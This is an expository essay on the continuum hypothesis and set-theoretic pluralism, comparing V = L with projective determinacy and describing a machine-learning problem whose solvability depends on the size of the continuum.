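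Weights that halve at each step along the series add up to 1. If the agent gives ½ to the universe it is in, ¼ to the next, ⅛ to the one after that and so on, the universes that agree with its own about CH get ½ + ⅛ + ¹⁄₃₂ + … = ⅔. CH's share is therefore ⅓ if the agent starts where CH is false, and ⅔ if it starts one step further on, where CH is true. An agent that wants a larger share for CH can get it by recalculating from the universe where CH is true, without changing anything in any universe.

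The survey *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2025) attributes to Hamkins the view that all universes have equal status. Equal status wouldn't yield equal weights, for the reason just given, and Hamkins himself writes that we may prefer some universes to others and need not regard them as equal. Someone with such a preference can use it to set the weights. The weighted goal then measures how closely the multiverse matches that preference, and an agent free to revise its preference can get any score it likes.

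### Can two people really mean different sets?

The goal about "the universe the agent is talking about" assumes that speakers can differ over which universe that is. There is a mathematical reason to doubt this, which the logician Jouko Väänänen calls internal categoricity. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (Meadows, 2025) explains how it works. Suppose Ann and Bob discuss the same objects, but each has their own notion of membership and accepts ZFC for it. ZFC's separation axiom is really a long list of axioms, under which any property one can express picks out a subset of any given set. Its replacement axiom is a similar list. Suppose also that Ann and Bob each let the properties in these axioms mention the other's notion of membership. Then Ann's sets and Bob's sets match exactly, and CH is true of hers if and only if it is true of his.

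For example, Ann and Bob can't disagree about which sets of whole numbers exist. If Bob has a set *r* of whole numbers, then Ann can express the property "belongs to *r*, in Bob's sense". By her own axiom, the whole numbers with that property form a set of hers, so she has *r* too.

Hamkins's reply to a similar argument by Donald Martin also applies here. The argument assumes a common background in which Ann and Bob can use both notions at once, and anyone who thinks that there are incompatible concepts of set will doubt that there is always such a background. On this view, Ann shouldn't apply her axioms to Bob's vocabulary. This position is coherent, but its drawback is that if Ann has adopted CH and Bob its negation, they can't combine all their mathematics in the way Väänänen describes without getting a contradiction. Meadows shows that the result also depends on the choice of axioms,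 since the theory of the multiverse described below is internally categorical on one choice and not on another. He leaves open what philosophers should conclude.

### A narrower multiverse

In Hamkins's multiverse, even statements of arithmetic may be true in some universes and false in others. He sees little reason why two concepts of set should share the same whole numbers, and he expects someone to eventually find a technique that does for arithmetic what forcing did for sets.

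Other versions admit fewer universes. The generic multiverse, which Woodin described to argue against it, starts with one universe and contains only those that can be reached from it in finitely many steps. Each step goes either to a universe that forcing produces from the current one, or to a universe from which forcing would produce the current one. A sentence counts as true if it holds in all of these universes. John Steel turned this idea into an axiomatic theory, MV, which is about both sets and "worlds" and is meant, like ZFC, to be a foundation for mathematics.

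Forcing doesn't change the whole numbers, so the same arithmetical sentences are true in all these universes. According to *Pluralistic Foundational Crisis?* (Meadows, 2016), if every universe contains unboundedly many measurable cardinals (a kind of large cardinal), the same holds for sentences of the form "there is a real number *x* such that for every real number *y* there is a real number *z* such that …", where the rest is arithmetical. CH is true in some universes and false in others, and Steel doesn't treat it as a definite question. Meadows writes of multiverse approaches generally that a question like CH is a "misleading way of asking which universe we happen to be working in".

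An agent with a truth goal about Goodstein's theorem can therefore accept Steel's multiverse without changing its goal. An agent with a truth goal about CH has the same four options as before, and may have a fifth. *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* describes versions of the generic multiverse in which a single core universe produces all the others. If there is a core, "CH holds in the core" has one truth value, which moving to another universe does not change. The agent would still need a reason to care more about the core than about the larger universes around it.

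### Koellner on consistency and truth

Because Hamkins lets the whole numbers vary, he faces an objection that Koellner makes in *Truth in Mathematics* to older forms of pluralism. In 1924 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that the axioms of mathematics are arbitrary stipulations, neither true nor false, and that we can only investigate such things as whether they are consistent. Koellner points out that "these axioms are consistent" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, so anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether they are consistent already accepts some arithmetical facts.

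Koellner adds that consistent theories needn't be equally good. By Rosser's version of the incompleteness theorem, for any suitable consistent theory T there is a sentence φ, of the form "every number passes a certain mechanical check", that T can neither prove nor refute. φ must be true, because T would refute it if some number failed the check. So T + "not φ" is a consistent theory that proves something false, as is T + "T is inconsistent".

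Hamkins could reply that the argument takes for granted which numbers there are. If the numbers vary between universes, φ is false in universes with extra numbers, and no universe is privileged so that we could call those numbers extra from there. On this reply, "ZFC is consistent" would also be true in some universes and false in others. Anyone who says that there is a universe for every consistent theory must then add that which theories are consistent depends on the universe. Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, remarks that this leads to pluralism about pluralism itself. He avoids the problem by making an exception for arithmetic.

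With that exception, Koellner's argument no longer applies to CH. ZFC with CH and ZFC with its negation prove the same arithmetical sentences, so if one proves a false arithmetical sentence, the other does too. Koellner argues that nothing known so far establishes pluralism about CH, though he doesn't claim to have shown that CH has a truth value. He also describes how future mathematics might establish pluralism, using as his model Einstein's discovery that whether two events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference. Physicists accepted this because a successful theory explained why there was no single true answer, not because they had long failed to find one.

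### Levy on selective doubt

Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, objects to trusting ZFC while doubting that CH has a truth value, a position many people find comfortable. He argues that anyone who has this doubt about CH should also doubt that third-order arithmetic is consistent. That theory, which covers whole numbers, sets of whole numbers, and sets of such sets, is much weaker than ZFC but can still state CH. By "doubt" he means not believing, rather than believing the opposite.

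Levy starts by doubting everything and lets only proof and intuition remove the doubt, not a long record without contradictions. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, up to about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and mathematicians still don't claim to know that it holds for the next even number. Levy then asks which intuition could convince us that third-order arithmetic is consistent. He finds only one that goes beyond sequences, the intuition of an arbitrary function, whose output for each input is chosen freely and independently. A set of real numbers corresponds to such a function, whose output for each real number is "in" or "out". Someone who trusts this intuition believes that all these functions exist. The axioms of third-order arithmetic are then true of them and so consistent, but CH is also a question about these functions, so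 it has an answer.

Someone who doesn't trust the intuition can't use it to support either consistency or definiteness. Levy insists that an intuition can't be accepted only in part, and gives geometry as a precedent. When mathematicians found geometrical intuition unreliable, they stopped allowing any appeal to it in proofs. Levy quotes Koellner's complaint that a concept clear enough to secure consistency but not clear enough to secure definiteness "is itself inherently unclear".

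If Levy is right, the multiverse view has a problem, because its universes are all supposed to satisfy some theory such as ZFC. If that theory is inconsistent, there are no universes, and the multiverse is what Levy calls a "nulliverse". Hamkins can't use forcing to answer this, because forcing only leads to a new universe from one that already exists.

The weakest part of the argument is the ban on inductive evidence. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the intuition is sound, in which case third-order arithmetic is certainly consistent. If the intuition is unsound, the agent relies on the record of decades without a contradiction and gives consistency a 95% chance. Overall, it should be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 98% confident that the theory is consistent, while having 40% doubt about whether CH has a truth value. Levy rejects this combination, but he can do so only by denying that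 the record supports anything like 95%.

Levy supports his position with an example he credits to Hamkins. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, many clever people had tried and failed to refute its negation, even though that negation was inconsistent. But few of them built large parts of mathematics on it, whereas mathematicians rely on theories like ZFC every day, so a contradiction in those theories has had far more chances to appear. Levy acknowledges a substantial literature that takes inductive evidence in mathematics seriously. An agent that has to act can hardly do without such evidence.

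Levy also argues that multiverse theorists misdescribe doubt about CH. Suppose someone is sure which real numbers exist but not which sets of real numbers exist. CH asserts that a certain pairing exists, so if any universe with all the real numbers contains that pairing, CH is true. Hamkins's switch confirms this. Adding a pairing is enough to turn CH on, but turning it off again requires adding real numbers. So an agent can treat CH as a switch only if it thinks the real numbers vary from one universe to another. Otherwise, its doubt must be about whether the collection of all sets of real numbers exists.

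### If there are only proofs

Woodin has argued that even the generic multiverse reduces set theory to a kind of formalism, though formalism proper has no universes to compare. *Formalism 25* (2025) remarks that the continuum problem is an obvious question for a realist about infinite totalities, which a formalist is not. For a formalist, the only facts about CH are facts about what can be proved from which axioms.

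A truth goal about CH then refers to nothing, and the nearest replacement is a proof goal. If the goal lists ZFC as its axioms, its value is 0, provided that ZFC is consistent. If it lists ZFC + CH, its value is 1, because CH has a one-line proof. Nothing the agent does, including adopting CH, changes the value in either case.

ZFC can prove CH only if ZFC is inconsistent, in which case it proves every statement. An agent offered a prize for writing down a proof of CH from ZFC will therefore look for a contradiction in ZFC. If it finds one, it can prove just as well that CH is false, so the proof would not satisfy someone who offered the prize because they favored CH.

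A formalist can still want CH to follow from a principle that people like for other reasons. There is a fact about whether a given principle implies CH, and someone who likes both CH and Freiling's axiom of symmetry may be disappointed to learn that they can't consistently have both. A formalist might also want CH to help prove theorems about whole numbers, but it can't help much, since ZFC alone already proves every such theorem that ZFC + CH does.

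All of this assumes that there are facts about what is provable. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested that mathematics not used in science shows only that if we accept certain axioms, we can prove certain theorems. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, objects that the claim that a theory T is consistent is mathematical too. T + Con(T) proves it, and T + "T is inconsistent" refutes it. If there is no fact beyond what each set of axioms proves, there is no fact about whether T is consistent. If T is a physical theory, there would then also be no fact about whether an experiment had confirmed it, because an inconsistent theory predicts everything.

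Carroll answered that if we actually built a machine to look for a contradiction, he would be happy to believe that it would never find one. He called this a question about physical reality. Clarke-Doane replies that nobody has run such a machine forever or ever will, so the question is about what would happen if someone did. Formalists about CH should therefore accept that there are facts about which proofs exist. If they do, a proof goal about CH is a truth goal about a machine that searches for proofs, and it is as meaningful as a goal about Goodstein's theorem.

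### Which axioms to use

A pluralist like Clarke-Doane thinks that once we know what is true in each universe and what follows from each list of axioms, there is nothing more to discover about CH except which universe our words refer to. But a mathematician who knows all this still has to decide which axioms to use. Clarke-Doane calls this a practical question and argues that no fact answers it, not even a fact about what we ought to do.

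Clarke-Doane reaches this conclusion through ethics. Suppose that besides the property of being what we ought to do there is a similar property, ought₂, and that the two sometimes disagree. For example, there might be a situation where we ought to kill one person to save five, but ought₂ not to. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide whether to kill the one. In geometry, by contrast, someone who knows what holds in the plane and what holds in the disc has no further question about whether the parallel postulate is true. He takes this difference to show that deciding what to do isn't a matter of finding out another fact.

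Clarke-Doane credits Das with the objection that the contrast between mathematics and ethics is false, because mathematical pluralism doesn't tell us what to do either. For instance, it doesn't tell us which notion of set to use. Clarke-Doane agrees that it doesn't tell us this, but answers that failing to tell us what to do is a problem only for ethics, since nobody expected mathematics to do so.

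Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, replies that even if there are many kinds of set-like things, at most one theory is right about the sets and the others are right about something else, so pluralism doesn't put rival theories on a par. The question "But which are the sets?" remains, just as "But what ought I to do?" does. On what he calls a dismissive reaction to Clarke-Doane, the two questions differ in that we care what we ought to do but hardly care which of many equally real things are the sets.

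On this reply, if "set" picks out one kind of thing, there is a fact about whether CH is true of it, and an agent that wants CH to be true may care about that fact even if nobody else does. But Eklund adds that, if there are so many set-like things, our use of the word may well not single out one kind, in which case there is no such fact. Where there is one, it depends on how people have used the word. An agent that cares about it therefore cares about usage as well as about sets, and could have got its wish if people had used the word differently.

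Sarah McGrath offers Clarke-Doane a different reply, that some facts do seem to settle a practical question, because facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane answers that one can know what will happen and still ask whether to form one's expectations accordingly. That may be so, but it is hard to imagine anyone having trouble with that question. Ordinarily an agent already has goals, and given those goals the facts do settle what to do.

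The set theorist who could prove either 10 theorems that assume CH or 20 that assume its negation is such a case. When she believed in one universe, her choice depended on how likely CH was to be true. If she becomes a pluralist and cares equally about theorems that hold in any universe, she should prove the 20, and there is no longer a question of whether CH is true. The facts settle her choice because she wants as many theorems as possible. They don't require her to want that, or rule out preferring the 10 theorems about universes in which CH holds. If she does prefer those, adopting CH is a good way to begin.

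## V = L and projective determinacy as candidate axioms

A mathematician who adopts CH because she prefers working where it holds has a reason to use the axiom but no reason to think it true. Set theorists who propose new axioms usually claim to have both kinds of reason. V = L and projective determinacy are two of their best-developed proposals. They contradict each other and each has had able defenders, so they are good cases for studying what separates an axiom we have reason to believe from one that is only convenient.

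### Every set in L

V is the universe of all sets. V = L is the axiom that every set belongs to L, Gödel's universe of sets built up in definable stages. It implies CH and settles many other questions that ZFC leaves open in set theory, algebra and analysis.

Besides settling many questions, V = L is safe, since adding it to ZFC can't introduce a contradiction that wasn't there already. Quine favoured it for its economy, because it stops what he considered gratuitous flights of higher set theory. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, quote the set theorist Keith Devlin, who in 1977 called V = L a natural axiom closely connected to the meaning of "set" and thought its answers were usually right.

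Most set theorists nevertheless reject V = L. Saharon Shelah asked, "Why the hell should it be true?" ZFC allows a set to have subsets that nobody could define, and it is hard to see why none should exist.

Many set theorists also think that V = L implies false statements about fairly simple sets of real numbers. Under V = L, a fairly simple definition orders the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many before it. If we colour a point (*x*, *y*) in a square with sides of length 1 black when *x* comes before *y* in this order, each horizontal line contains only countably many black points, so black takes up none of its length. Each vertical line contains only countably many points that aren't black, so black takes up all of its length. Adding up the horizontal lines gives the black region an area of 0, but adding up the vertical lines gives it an area of 1, so it can't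 have an area. CH alone implies that such regions exist, but V = L implies that one of them has a fairly simple definition, and many set theorists expect regions with simple definitions to have areas.

### Scott's theorem

The complaint that has counted for most is about large cardinals. In 1961 Dana Scott proved that if V = L, there are no measurable cardinals. An uncountable cardinal κ is measurable if one can sort the subsets of a set of size κ into "large" and "small" so that:

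- exactly one of any subset and its complement is large;
- every subset with a single member is small;
- fewer than κ small subsets always make a small subset when combined.

This resembles giving every set of angles on Hoek's spinner a chance, except that here every chance is 0 or 1.

Suppose that V = L and that there are measurable cardinals, and let κ be the smallest. From the sorting one can construct a map *j* from V into a universe M that lies inside V and contains all the ordinals. Whatever holds of a set *x* in V holds of *j*(*x*) in M, and *j*(κ) is larger than κ. Since V = L and L is the smallest universe that contains all the ordinals, M must be the whole of V. Since κ is the smallest measurable cardinal in V, *j*(κ) is the smallest measurable cardinal in M. But M is V, so κ and *j*(κ) are both the smallest measurable cardinal in V, which is impossible because *j*(κ) is larger.

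An agent that adopts V = L because it wants CH to be true also commits itself to the claim that there are no measurable cardinals, even if it has never thought about them.

### Maddy's argument that V = L is restrictive

The philosopher Penelope Maddy developed set theorists' dislike of V = L into an argument against it. Its main principle, which she calls "maximize", is that set theory should allow as much as possible to exist. According to *Maddy's views*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, she uses the history of functions as an example. Mathematicians kept widening the notion until any assignment of outputs to inputs counted as a function, and V = L would reverse this kind of widening by narrowing the idea of an arbitrary set.

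Hamkins gives a simple version of Maddy's argument against V = L in *A multiverse perspective on the axiom of constructibility* (2012). If there is a measurable cardinal, then there is a set of whole numbers called 0<sup>♯</sup> ("zero sharp") that isn't in L, and its existence implies that some structures are not isomorphic to any structure in L. Someone who adopts V = L gives these up. Steel adds that a believer in large cardinals can understand everything a believer in V = L says by reading "every set" as "every set in L", but that no such translation works the other way.

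Hamkins replies that the argument assumes a single, completed sequence of ordinals. If any universe can be part of a taller one, as he thinks, then a universe with many measurable cardinals may be a countable set inside a larger universe in which V = L. People who work in the larger universe can still study those cardinals inside that countable set. This reply won't persuade someone who thinks there is only one universe, for whom V = L means that measurable cardinals don't exist.

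Maddy also tried to define "restrictive" precisely. Roughly, a theory T is restrictive if some consistent theory that contradicts T proves that the universe of sets contains a smaller universe satisfying T, while no consistent strengthening of T can properly do the same for that theory. V = L counts as restrictive, as she wanted. But Steel found that ZFC with a measurable cardinal does too, and Benedikt Löwe showed that even ZFC does. Hamkins adds another example, the theory that there are unboundedly many inaccessible cardinals (a smaller kind of large cardinal), which Maddy regards as the opposite of restrictive. So the intuition against V = L may be sound, but nobody can yet use this definition to check it.

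In *Maddy and Mathematics*, Roland (2007) raises the more basic objection that Maddy's account doesn't adequately explain what justifies axioms and seems unable to explain why mathematical practice should be reliable. Even if favoring axioms that allow more sets is a good policy for set theorists, it doesn't follow that those sets exist.

### A game of digits

Projective determinacy is about infinitely long games. In such a game, Ann and Bob first agree on a set A of infinite sequences of digits. They then take turns choosing digits, with Ann going first. Ann wins if the resulting sequence belongs to A, and otherwise Bob wins.

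Let A contain the sequences that end by repeating one block of digits forever, as the decimals of fractions do. There are only countably many of these, so Bob can list them. On his first turn he chooses the second digit of the sequence, making it differ from the second digit of the first sequence on his list. On his next turn he chooses the fourth digit, making it differ from the fourth digit of the second sequence, and so on. If the list begins 0000…, 1111…, he could play 1 and then 2. The finished sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so Bob has a winning strategy, meaning that he can win whatever Ann does.

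If the game stopped after ten digits, one player would have a winning strategy for any set A. We can find out which player by marking every finished game with its winner and working backwards to the start. A position is a win for the player about to move if some digit leads to a position marked as a win for that player. Otherwise it is a win for the opponent. An infinite game has no last move to work back from, and the axiom of choice implies that for some sets A neither player has a winning strategy.

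Those sets are hard to describe, so one can still hope that every game with a definable set A has a winning strategy for one side. David Gale and Frank Stewart proved this in 1953 for games in which any win for Bob is certain after finitely many moves. Donald Martin proved it in 1974 for all sets built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. ZFC cannot prove it for much larger classes of sets.

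The projective sets go further. They start with closed sets, which contain all their own limit points, in any number of dimensions. One may take the complement of a set, or project it, as a solid casts a shadow on a wall, and repeat these operations any finite number of times. Projective determinacy (PD) is the axiom that one player has a winning strategy whenever A is projective. (The usual version has the players choose whole numbers instead of digits, but the two are equivalent.)

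PD implies that every projective region has an area. This contradicts V = L, because if V = L, the black region in the square is projective but has no area. PD also implies that any uncountable projective set of real numbers has as many members as the whole line, so no projective set is a counterexample to CH.

### How large cardinals give winning strategies

In 1970 Martin proved that if there is a measurable cardinal, one player has a winning strategy in each of the simplest games that ZFC cannot settle. In these games, the digits gradually determine an ordering, and Ann wins if the finished ordering contains no endless descent. Martin modified the game so that Ann must also label the items in the ordering with ordinals below the measurable cardinal, keeping the labels in the same order as the items. If she ever fails, she loses at once. Any win for Bob in the new game therefore comes after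 finitely many moves, so by Gale and Stewart's theorem one player has a winning strategy for it.

If that player is Ann, she can use the strategy in the original game and keep the labels to herself, because the labels guarantee that there is no endless descent. If it is Bob, his strategy depends on labels that Ann doesn't announce in the original game, but the measurable cardinal lets him choose his digits without them. In each position, his strategy gives one particular digit in reply to a large collection of possible labels, in the sense of "large" that the cardinal supplies, and he plays that digit. If Ann still won, the ordering would contain no endless descent, and she could have picked labels to which Bob's strategy replied with exactly the digits he played. She would then have beaten his winning strategy in the new game, which is impossible.

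Extending this to all projective games took until 1985, in steps described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013). Woodin derived PD in 1979, but from assumptions that turned out to contradict the axiom of choice and may contradict the other axioms too. Martin and Steel then proved PD from Woodin cardinals alone, which are far stronger than measurable cardinals but not known to cause any contradiction. If there are *n* Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them all, the games at level *n* + 1 of the projective sets have winning strategies. Roughly, each Woodin cardinal allows one more round of complement and projection. If there are infinitely many, every projective game has a winning strategy.

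### Reasons from the concept of set and reasons from success

Gödel distinguished two kinds of reason for accepting an axiom. An intrinsic reason is that the axiom follows from the concept of set. He thought that this concept involves repeatedly forming sets of things already given, and so suggests axioms asserting that the process goes on further than ZFC can prove. The axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists is an example. An extrinsic reason is that the axiom is successful. Gödel wrote that an axiom with enough verifiable consequences and powerful new methods would deserve acceptance "in the same sense as any well-established physical theory".

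Intrinsic reasons seem to fall well short of justifying PD. Some philosophers argue that they justify only reflection principles, according to which anything true of the whole universe is true of some stage of it. Koellner showed that a large family of these principles leaves open questions that PD settles. Someone who accepts PD needs extrinsic reasons, and Maddy (2000) explains in *Programs in Naturalism* that she meant to make room for these without rejecting intrinsic ones.

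Devlin claimed that V = L has both intrinsic support, as part of what "set" means, and extrinsic support, as a source of correct answers. The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction therefore doesn't decide between V = L and PD. But PD proves sentences about whole numbers that ZFC alone doesn't, while V = L, like CH, adds none.

| | V = L | Projective determinacy |
|---|---|---|
| CH | True | Left open |
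| Measurable cardinals | None exist | Exist at least in universes inside V |
| Projective regions without an area | Exist | Don't exist |
| New theorems about whole numbers | None | Many, such as that ZFC with a measurable cardinal is consistent |
| Could adding it to ZFC introduce a contradiction? | No | Not as far as anyone knows |

An agent that accepts PD is therefore predicting that certain machines will never halt, and it could be proved wrong. According to Koellner, Woodin announced in Vienna in 2006 that if anyone found a contradiction in the theory of infinitely many Woodin cardinals, he would resign his post and demand that it go to the finder. Accepting V = L carries no comparable risk, but for the same reason the axiom has no arithmetical successes to its credit.

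### Koellner's case for determinacy

Koellner argues that we now have good theoretical reasons for answers to the questions of second-order arithmetic, which is about whole numbers and sets of them. He defends an axiom slightly stronger than PD. The stronger axiom is about games that use sets from L(ℝ), a universe that starts with all the real numbers and then, like L, adds only what one can define.

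The axiom has consequences that many specialists find plausible. For instance, Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. If the axiom is true, no such pieces are in L(ℝ). Woodin proved that a list of such plausible consequences implies the axiom, so no rival can have all of them, which physicists can never show about a theory. But if the consequences are equivalent to the axiom, it can't be more certain than they are, and someone who doubts them has no reason to accept it.

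Koellner also relies on agreement between seemingly unrelated subjects. Large cardinal axioms imply determinacy axioms, which are about games, and determinacy for L(ℝ) is equivalent to the existence of inner universes with certain large cardinals. Even some theories that contradict each other imply determinacy for L(ℝ), and Koellner thinks that every sufficiently strong natural theory does.

The word "natural" matters here. One can combine V = L with the claim that some countable set is a model of ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals. This theory is stronger than Koellner's axiom, in that it proves the axiom consistent with ZFC, yet it implies that the axiom is false. Koellner could say that nobody would propose such a theory on its own merits. Hamkins, who thinks that large cardinals and V = L can both hold as one moves up through the multiverse, might not find it strange.

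The last part of the case for PD concerns completeness. If there are enough Woodin cardinals, forcing can't change the truth of any sentence about L(ℝ). Once mathematicians accept PD, hardly any question they had asked about sets of whole numbers remains open. This completeness doesn't extend to CH, which concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers, and Koellner leaves CH unsettled.

### Disagreement about the data

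Koellner compares plausible consequences to observations in physics. Ash and Clarke-Doane think this comparison fails. Physicists who believe in dark matter and those who change the law of gravity instead accept the same observations and disagree about how to explain them, but mathematicians who argue about axioms often don't accept the same data. The logician Harvey Friedman wrote that many mathematicians have no direct intuition about complicated sets of reals, and so no intuitive reason to reject V = L. Ronald Jensen, who did much of the fundamental work on L, attributed such disputes to deep differences in mathematical taste.

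Koellner wrote that PD is widely accepted among set theorists who know the relevant theorems. Ash and Clarke-Doane answer that people's intuitions often seem to depend on where they studied and with whom. They point out that Koellner studied with Woodin, and ask whether he would have had the same intuitions if he had studied with Jensen. They also think a majority counts for less in mathematics than in science, because evolution gives us some reason to expect most people's eyesight to be accurate but no reason to expect their intuitions about infinite sets to be.

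This is a serious objection to the claim that the plausible consequences are data. It has less force against the rest of Koellner's case, because everyone, including Jensen's students, can check the theorems that link determinacy to large cardinals. Someone without intuitions about projective sets could still be impressed that such different assumptions lead to the same conclusion. But how impressed they should be depends on which assumptions count as natural, and training may affect that judgment too.

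### Two kinds of ignorance

Someone who admits not knowing whether CH is true is ignorant in a different way from someone who is sure about PD for a bad reason. Barton's *Independence and Ignorance* calls the first kind of ignorance conscious and the second opaque. If I have never looked at the mileage on my father's car, I know that I don't know it. If I misread 30,000 as 20,000, I wrongly think I know it.

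Barton argues that set theorists who believe in one universe are more likely to be opaquely ignorant about PD than about CH, because few of them claim to know whether CH is true. They might believe PD because they believe in Woodin cardinals, and PD might be true even though no Woodin cardinals exist. They would then be right about PD for the wrong reason. Similarly, anyone who accepted PD because of Woodin's 1979 derivation relied on assumptions that contradict the axiom of choice, even if PD is true.

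Barton recommends studying rival theories, even to someone convinced that only one is right. If a natural new principle turned out to imply PD, that would strengthen the case for PD, and if it implied that there are no Woodin cardinals, that would weaken the usual explanation of why PD is true. An agent that instead adopts an axiom because it likes the result no longer recognizes that it doesn't know whether CH is true, and unless it was lucky, it is now confident in a wrong answer.

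### Would the agent accept the axiom if it had no stake in the answer?

An agent can catch some of its own bad reasons by checking whether it would give them the same weight if they supported an axiom with the opposite consequence. Suppose it wants CH to be true and is impressed that V = L, which implies CH, settles many questions that forcing leaves open. Woodin's star axiom also settles many such questions, but it implies that CH is false. If the agent counts settling these questions as a strong point for V = L and a weak one for the star axiom, its wish has affected its judgement. It could guard against this by writing down what would count in favour of an axiom before working out what the axiom implies about CH, or by showing its reasons to someone who hopes CH is false.

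PD easily passes this test for CH, because it leaves CH open and so doesn't favour either answer someone might hope for. But people have other stakes in axioms. Hamkins writes that large cardinals express set theorists' dreams of what their subject can achieve. A set theorist who rejects V = L because it would close off her favourite part of mathematics also has a stake. She has a good reason not to work with V = L, but it gives her little reason to think the axiom is false.

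Chow (2022), in *Meta-mathematics*, distinguishes believing an axiom from using it. Mathematicians often prove theorems that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and their colleagues accept this practice. Chow thinks they could come to use a new set-theoretic axiom in the same way if it led to enough interesting results in ordinary mathematics. An agent may consult its own preferences when deciding whether to use an axiom, but when deciding whether to believe it, the agent should ask what it would think without those preferences.

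The question doesn't rule out every bad reason for accepting an axiom. An agent with no wishes about sets would pass even if it accepted PD only because its teachers did.

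## Learning and ethics problems whose solutions depend on set theory

An agent that cares about advertising, or about the welfare of future generations, may have a stake in the size of the continuum, because some problems in machine learning and ethics are about whether a certain kind of method exists. In mathematics a method is a function, which assigns an output to every input whether or not anyone can calculate it. Since functions are sets, whether the method exists can depend on which sets exist.

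### Choosing an audience from a sample

Suppose a website owner has seen a sample of visitors and wants to choose one advertisement from a large stock so that it appeals to most later visitors. Each advertisement appeals to a different finite set of people. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, study an abstract version in which people are points in the interval from 0 to 1 and every finite set of points has an advertisement. A learner sees a fixed number of random draws from an unknown probability distribution, which we can assume puts all its probability on finitely many points, and must then name a finite set. A good learner has at least a two-thirds chance of naming a set that contains more than two thirds of the probability, whatever the distribution.

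Naming the points already seen isn't enough. If the probability is spread evenly over a million points, 100 draws cover at most a ten-thousandth of it.

If the points were whole numbers, the learner could name every number up to the largest one drawn. Three draws would be enough, because this method fails only if all three land among low numbers with a total probability of at most two thirds, and the chance of that is at most 8/27. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, compares the method to estimating how many tanks Germany had built from the highest serial number on a captured tank. The method doesn't work in the interval, where infinitely many points lie below any point except 0.

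### How the size of the continuum comes in

Ben-David and colleagues relate the learning problem to a game for two partners. Alice receives a finite set of points and passes some of them to Bob, who must reply with a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. They can agree on a strategy beforehand. The question is whether they can limit how many points Alice passes, however many she receives.

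If CH is true, the points can be put in an order in which each has only countably many before it. For every point *x*, Alice and Bob agree on a way of numbering the points before it. Suppose Alice receives *x*, *y* and *z*, where *x* comes last in the order and, among the points before *x*, *y* is number 17 and *z* is number 4. She passes on *x* and *y*. Bob replies with *x* and every point before it whose number is at most 17, which is a finite set that includes *z*. The same method works for any finite number of points, so Alice never needs to pass on more than two.

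This strategy gives a learner, which works out Bob's reply to every pair of points in its sample and names all the points in those replies. If we draw 18 points and set one aside at random, the learner sees the other 17. Alice would pass on two of the 18, and Bob's reply to those two contains all 18, so the learner names the point set aside unless it is one of Alice's two, which has a chance of 2/18. On average, then, the learner misses at most a ninth of the probability, so the chance that it misses a third or more is at most a third.

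If the continuum is ℵ₂, a point can have ℵ₁ points before it. Alice passes on the last point and uses the earlier strategy for the rest, so she passes on three points in all. She has to pass on one more point each time the continuum is one ℵ larger.

| Size of the continuum | Points Alice passes on | Draws that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| ℵ₁ (CH is true) | 2 | 17 |
| ℵ₂ | 3 | 26 |
| ℵ₁₇ | 18 | 161 |
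| Larger than ℵ<sub>ω</sub> | No limit works | No number is enough |

Alice can't manage with fewer points. Suppose that the continuum is ℵ₂ and that passing on two points is enough whenever she receives three. Choose ℵ₁ of the points. Bob's replies to pairs of these contain only ℵ₁ points in total, so some point *x* is in none of them. If Alice receives *x* and two of the chosen points, she must pass on *x*, because otherwise Bob's reply would lack it. She can then pass on only one of the other two, so one point is enough whenever she receives two of the chosen points. Repeating the argument with ℵ₀ of those points would require Bob to name, without receiving anything, a finite set that contains whichever of infinitely many points Alice holds, which is impossible.

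If the continuum is larger than ℵ<sub>ω</sub>, this argument can take any number of steps down, so no limit works. There is also no learner, because a successful learner must often name points it hasn't seen, so Alice could use it to decide which points to leave out. A learner therefore exists exactly when the continuum is smaller than ℵ<sub>ω</sub>. ZFC does not settle whether it is, since the continuum is ℵ₁ under CH and Cohen's method can make it larger than ℵ<sub>ω</sub>.

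### A learner that nobody can use

Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, thinks the problem may not be so undecidable after all, because no algorithm solves it. He considers Borel functions, which are roughly those built from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits. They include every function a computer could calculate, and many more.

Suppose first that Alice's choice is continuous, so that moving her points slightly never makes her switch from leaving out, say, the largest to leaving out the middle one. Any three points can slide to the positions of any other three without passing each other, so she must always leave out the point of the same rank. If that is the largest, Bob receives the two smaller points and has to list infinitely many points that could have been the third. Hart shows that the same difficulty rules out every Borel function. This is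 a theorem of ZFC, so it holds whether or not CH is true. He suggests that the paper's title should have been "EMX-learning is impossible" (EMX, the name of the learning problem, is short for "estimating the maximum").

An agent that ignored this could lose money by adopting CH. Suppose an opponent picks 1,000 points in the interval at random, shows the agent 17 draws from them, and offers a prize for naming a finite set that contains more than two thirds of the 1,000 points. The agent proves from CH that a learner needs only 17 draws, so it pays to enter. But the opponent picked the unseen points independently of the seen ones, so any finite set the agent can work out has no chance of containing an unseen point and will cover at most 1.7% of the points.

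This calculation doesn't refute CH, because it assumes that there is a probability of an unseen point lying in the named set, and no such probability exists for the function that CH provides. Freiling's argument about darts has the same gap, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that their result is closely related to his axiom. The agent's mistake was to act as if it had a winning function when it had only a proof that one exists. Believing CH was not the mistake, since CH may be true.

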